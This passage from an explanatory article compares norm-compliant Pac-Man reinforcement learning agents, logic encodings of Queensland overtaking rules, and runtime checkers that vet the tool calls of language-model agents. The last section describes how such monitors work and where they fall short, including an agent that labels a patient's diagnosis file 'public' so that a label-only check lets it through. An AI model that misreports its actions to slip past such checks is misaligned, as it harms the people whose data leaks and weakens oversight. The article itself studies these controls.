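| Hungry | 14% | – | 65% | 1,260 |

The vegan agent ate about one ghost in a thousand games, fewer than the agents that used features. The vegetarian agent did worse because scared ghosts turn very pale, and pale orange and pale blue ghosts are hard to tell apart in a greyscale image. The best agent with a duty to eat broke that duty in 7% of games and won 86%, similar to the results of the agents that used features.

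Training failed for all three norm bases that combine the duty to eat with a ban on eating. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay in the penalty for not eating a ghost. That penalty comes only when the score reaches 100, many moves after the last chance to chase a ghost, while the penalty for eating one is immediate. The network has to connect the late penalty with those earlier moves even though the immediate penalty discourages eating. Neufeld and colleagues suggest giving the agent intermediate rewards for progress, as other researchers do, but expect that such techniques would need considerable changes to work with norms.

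### Comparison with planning and filtering

Neufeld and colleagues compared their feature-based agents with published results for policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL. Policy fixes correct a policy by planning a few moves ahead, and OFTEN-DEEPRL trains a network on such plans.

| Method | Vegan: games won | Vegan: score | Vegan: violations | Vegetarian: games won | Vegetarian: score | Vegetarian: violations |
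|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.009 | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 89% | 839 | 0.005 | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | 88% | 793 | 0.19 | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

Restraining bolts clearly did best on the vegan norm. The vegetarian results are mixed, since DQN scored highest but committed more violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL, and PPO committed the fewest but scored well below both. The bolts used more training games, but they need neither a planner nor a model of the environment. The comparison covers only these two norm bases because the planning methods can't handle the duty to eat by a deadline.

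The supervisor's older figures under the vegan norm, 0.02 and 0.04 ghosts eaten per game, look worse than the bolts' 0.005 and 0.009, but the test conditions differed. The supervisor was tested in the 20-by-11 maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid. However, its agents chose moves from a few weighted features after 250 games of training, while the bolts had the advantage of neural networks and millions of training steps. Because of these differences, the figures can't show whether training on penalties beats filtering. Putting a filter on the unrestrained network in the new maze would be a fairer test.

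Even if the bolts performed better in that test, they would still give less assurance about each action than a filter does, and changing a norm could require repeating both the search for penalties and the training.

### Where the labels come from

The agents that learn from images rely on the game's own records, not the images, to identify violations. These records supply labels such as "Pac-Man has eaten the orange ghost", and both the automata and the penalties depend on them. So the experiments show that a network can learn from images how to comply when a separate source reports every violation correctly.

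Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels. They warn that a faulty detector would cause missed and undeserved penalties, slow training and produce worse policies. For a rough estimate of the method's sensitivity to such errors, suppose a detector mistakes one eaten food pellet in a hundred for an eaten ghost. The penalty of 1,637 points per violation is large enough to make violations rare, but it also magnifies these false alarms, so each pellet would bring an average penalty of about 16 points and a reward of 10. Apart from the bonus for winning, the agent would do better to avoid food.

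A filter with a faulty detector sometimes forbids a harmless action or allows a bad one, but the underlying policy stays the same, so a better detector fixes the problem without retraining.

### Queensland's overtaking rules

Traffic law shows how much work the labels involve. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded that Australian state's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, the supervisor's own language. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In their notation, where [F] marks a prohibition and [P] a permission, it becomes

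$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{140}:&\quad \Rightarrow [F]\ \mathit{overtake}\\
r_{140exc}:&\quad \mathit{clearView},\ \mathit{canSafelyOvertake} \Rightarrow [P]\ \mathit{overtake}\\
&\quad r_{140exc} > r_{140}
\end{aligned}
$$

The logic takes three lines and has the same form as the red-light rule. The difficult terms are "clear view" and "safely", which the law leaves to the driver's judgement. Bhuiyan and colleagues built a structured database of the vehicle's behaviour and surroundings, with 63 classes of things and 96 properties. They then wrote 694 queries to determine which labels were true. Some queries look up a fact, such as the type of vehicle. Others retrieve speeds and positions, which the program uses to calculate, for example, whether another vehicle is approaching. Those calculations give the law's vague terms a definite meaning, so a person who disputes a verdict may need to challenge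 a distance threshold rather than a norm.

The data came from an advanced driving simulator. One 11.1-second manoeuvre produced 222 snapshots, or one every 50 milliseconds. The system checks recorded manoeuvres against the rules, so it does not have to run in real time. A supervisor that had to approve every snapshot would have little time to spare, since handling a deadlock in Pac-Man took about 46 milliseconds with far fewer facts. The group later ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios and judged the framework promising.

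Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) moved from checking manoeuvres to choosing them in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*. Like the supervisor, *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) separates the rules from the vehicle's decision making, so that any autonomous vehicle could use the same rules. These projects suggest that the logic can represent real traffic rules, but they do not test how a reinforcement learning agent drives under those rules. Neufeld and colleagues still listed autonomous driving as future work in 2026.

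Writing the rules is slow and requires people who understand both the law and the logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explores using large language models to translate legal text into rules. This could reduce the labour, but someone would still have to check the result, since even experts in the logic made a mistake when describing which ghosts were in Pac-Man's range.

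### Checking the actions of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, for example to send a payment or delete a file. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 check these calls against written rules before they take effect. The closest to a normative supervisor is AgenticRei, which Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. It handles one action as follows:

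1. It intercepts the tool call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "payments agent, execute, high-value transaction".
2. A logic engine outside the language model checks this against permissions, prohibitions and stated priorities.
3. If the action is permitted, it goes ahead, and the agent receives a note of any duties that follow from it.
4. If the action is prohibited, or if no rule permits it, the agent receives an error message instead.

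Many ingredients have counterparts in the supervisor. A stated priority between two rules works like the superiority relation. A class hierarchy plays the role of constitutive norms, so a ban on reading protected health information also covers genetic test results. Dispensations, which release an agent from a duty, are an addition. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must report it within 15 days unless the customer belongs to an exempt class.

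The supervisor allows any action it can't prove forbidden, whereas AgenticRei refuses any action that no rule permits. Refusing by default is safer when a prohibition has been left out of the rules, but it blocks acceptable actions when a permission has been left out. Taken on its own, the sample payments policy that Joshi and colleagues print permits only payments that a treasury officer has approved, so the agent could not make even a small payment without that approval. Refusing by default also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. A payments agent can usually wait, but a car on a motorway and Pac-Man between two ghosts cannot, so the supervisor needs a way to choose the lesser evil.

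In preliminary measurements on a single machine, a check took less than 10 milliseconds, and the logic itself took less than one. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype and worked through five example policies, but they report no test of how an agent behaves under the rules, such as how often it still completes its task. The prototype simulates credential verification, which some of the permissions depend on.

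When a language-model agent's action is refused, it has no list of Q-values to pick the next-best action from. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets designers choose among four responses to a rule violation: stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action instead, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it plan a correction. According to Joshi and colleagues, AgentSpec covers embodied agents and autonomous vehicles as well as agents that write code.

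Other systems check the order of actions. *Soteria* (2026) uses formulas about an agent's whole record of tool calls. One of its examples requires that before an agent cancels a reservation, it must have looked up the same reservation:

$$\forall c_1 : \mathit{Cancel}(x).\ \exists c_2 : \mathit{Get}(x').\ \ c_2 \prec c_1 \wedge x = x'$$

A program can decide this at the moment of cancellation, because everything the formula mentions has already happened. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) likewise restricts its rules to tool outputs from earlier steps. Duties about the future are harder to enforce, because blocking actions can prevent an unauthorised payment but can't make an agent file a report within 15 days. AgenticRei records the duty, tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the report is missing. Joshi and colleagues are working on verifiable receipts, which would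 let the system confirm that someone had received the report.

Labels are easier to obtain for tool calls than on the road, because a tool call is structured data with named fields. But a field can be wrong, as when an agent labels a file "public" even though it contains a patient's diagnosis, and a check of the label alone would let the file through. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the value of a structured field from the content of the accompanying text, and treats both as things to monitor. It also covers where an action takes effect, since a list of forbidden destinations can't express a rule about keeping a certain distance from a place.
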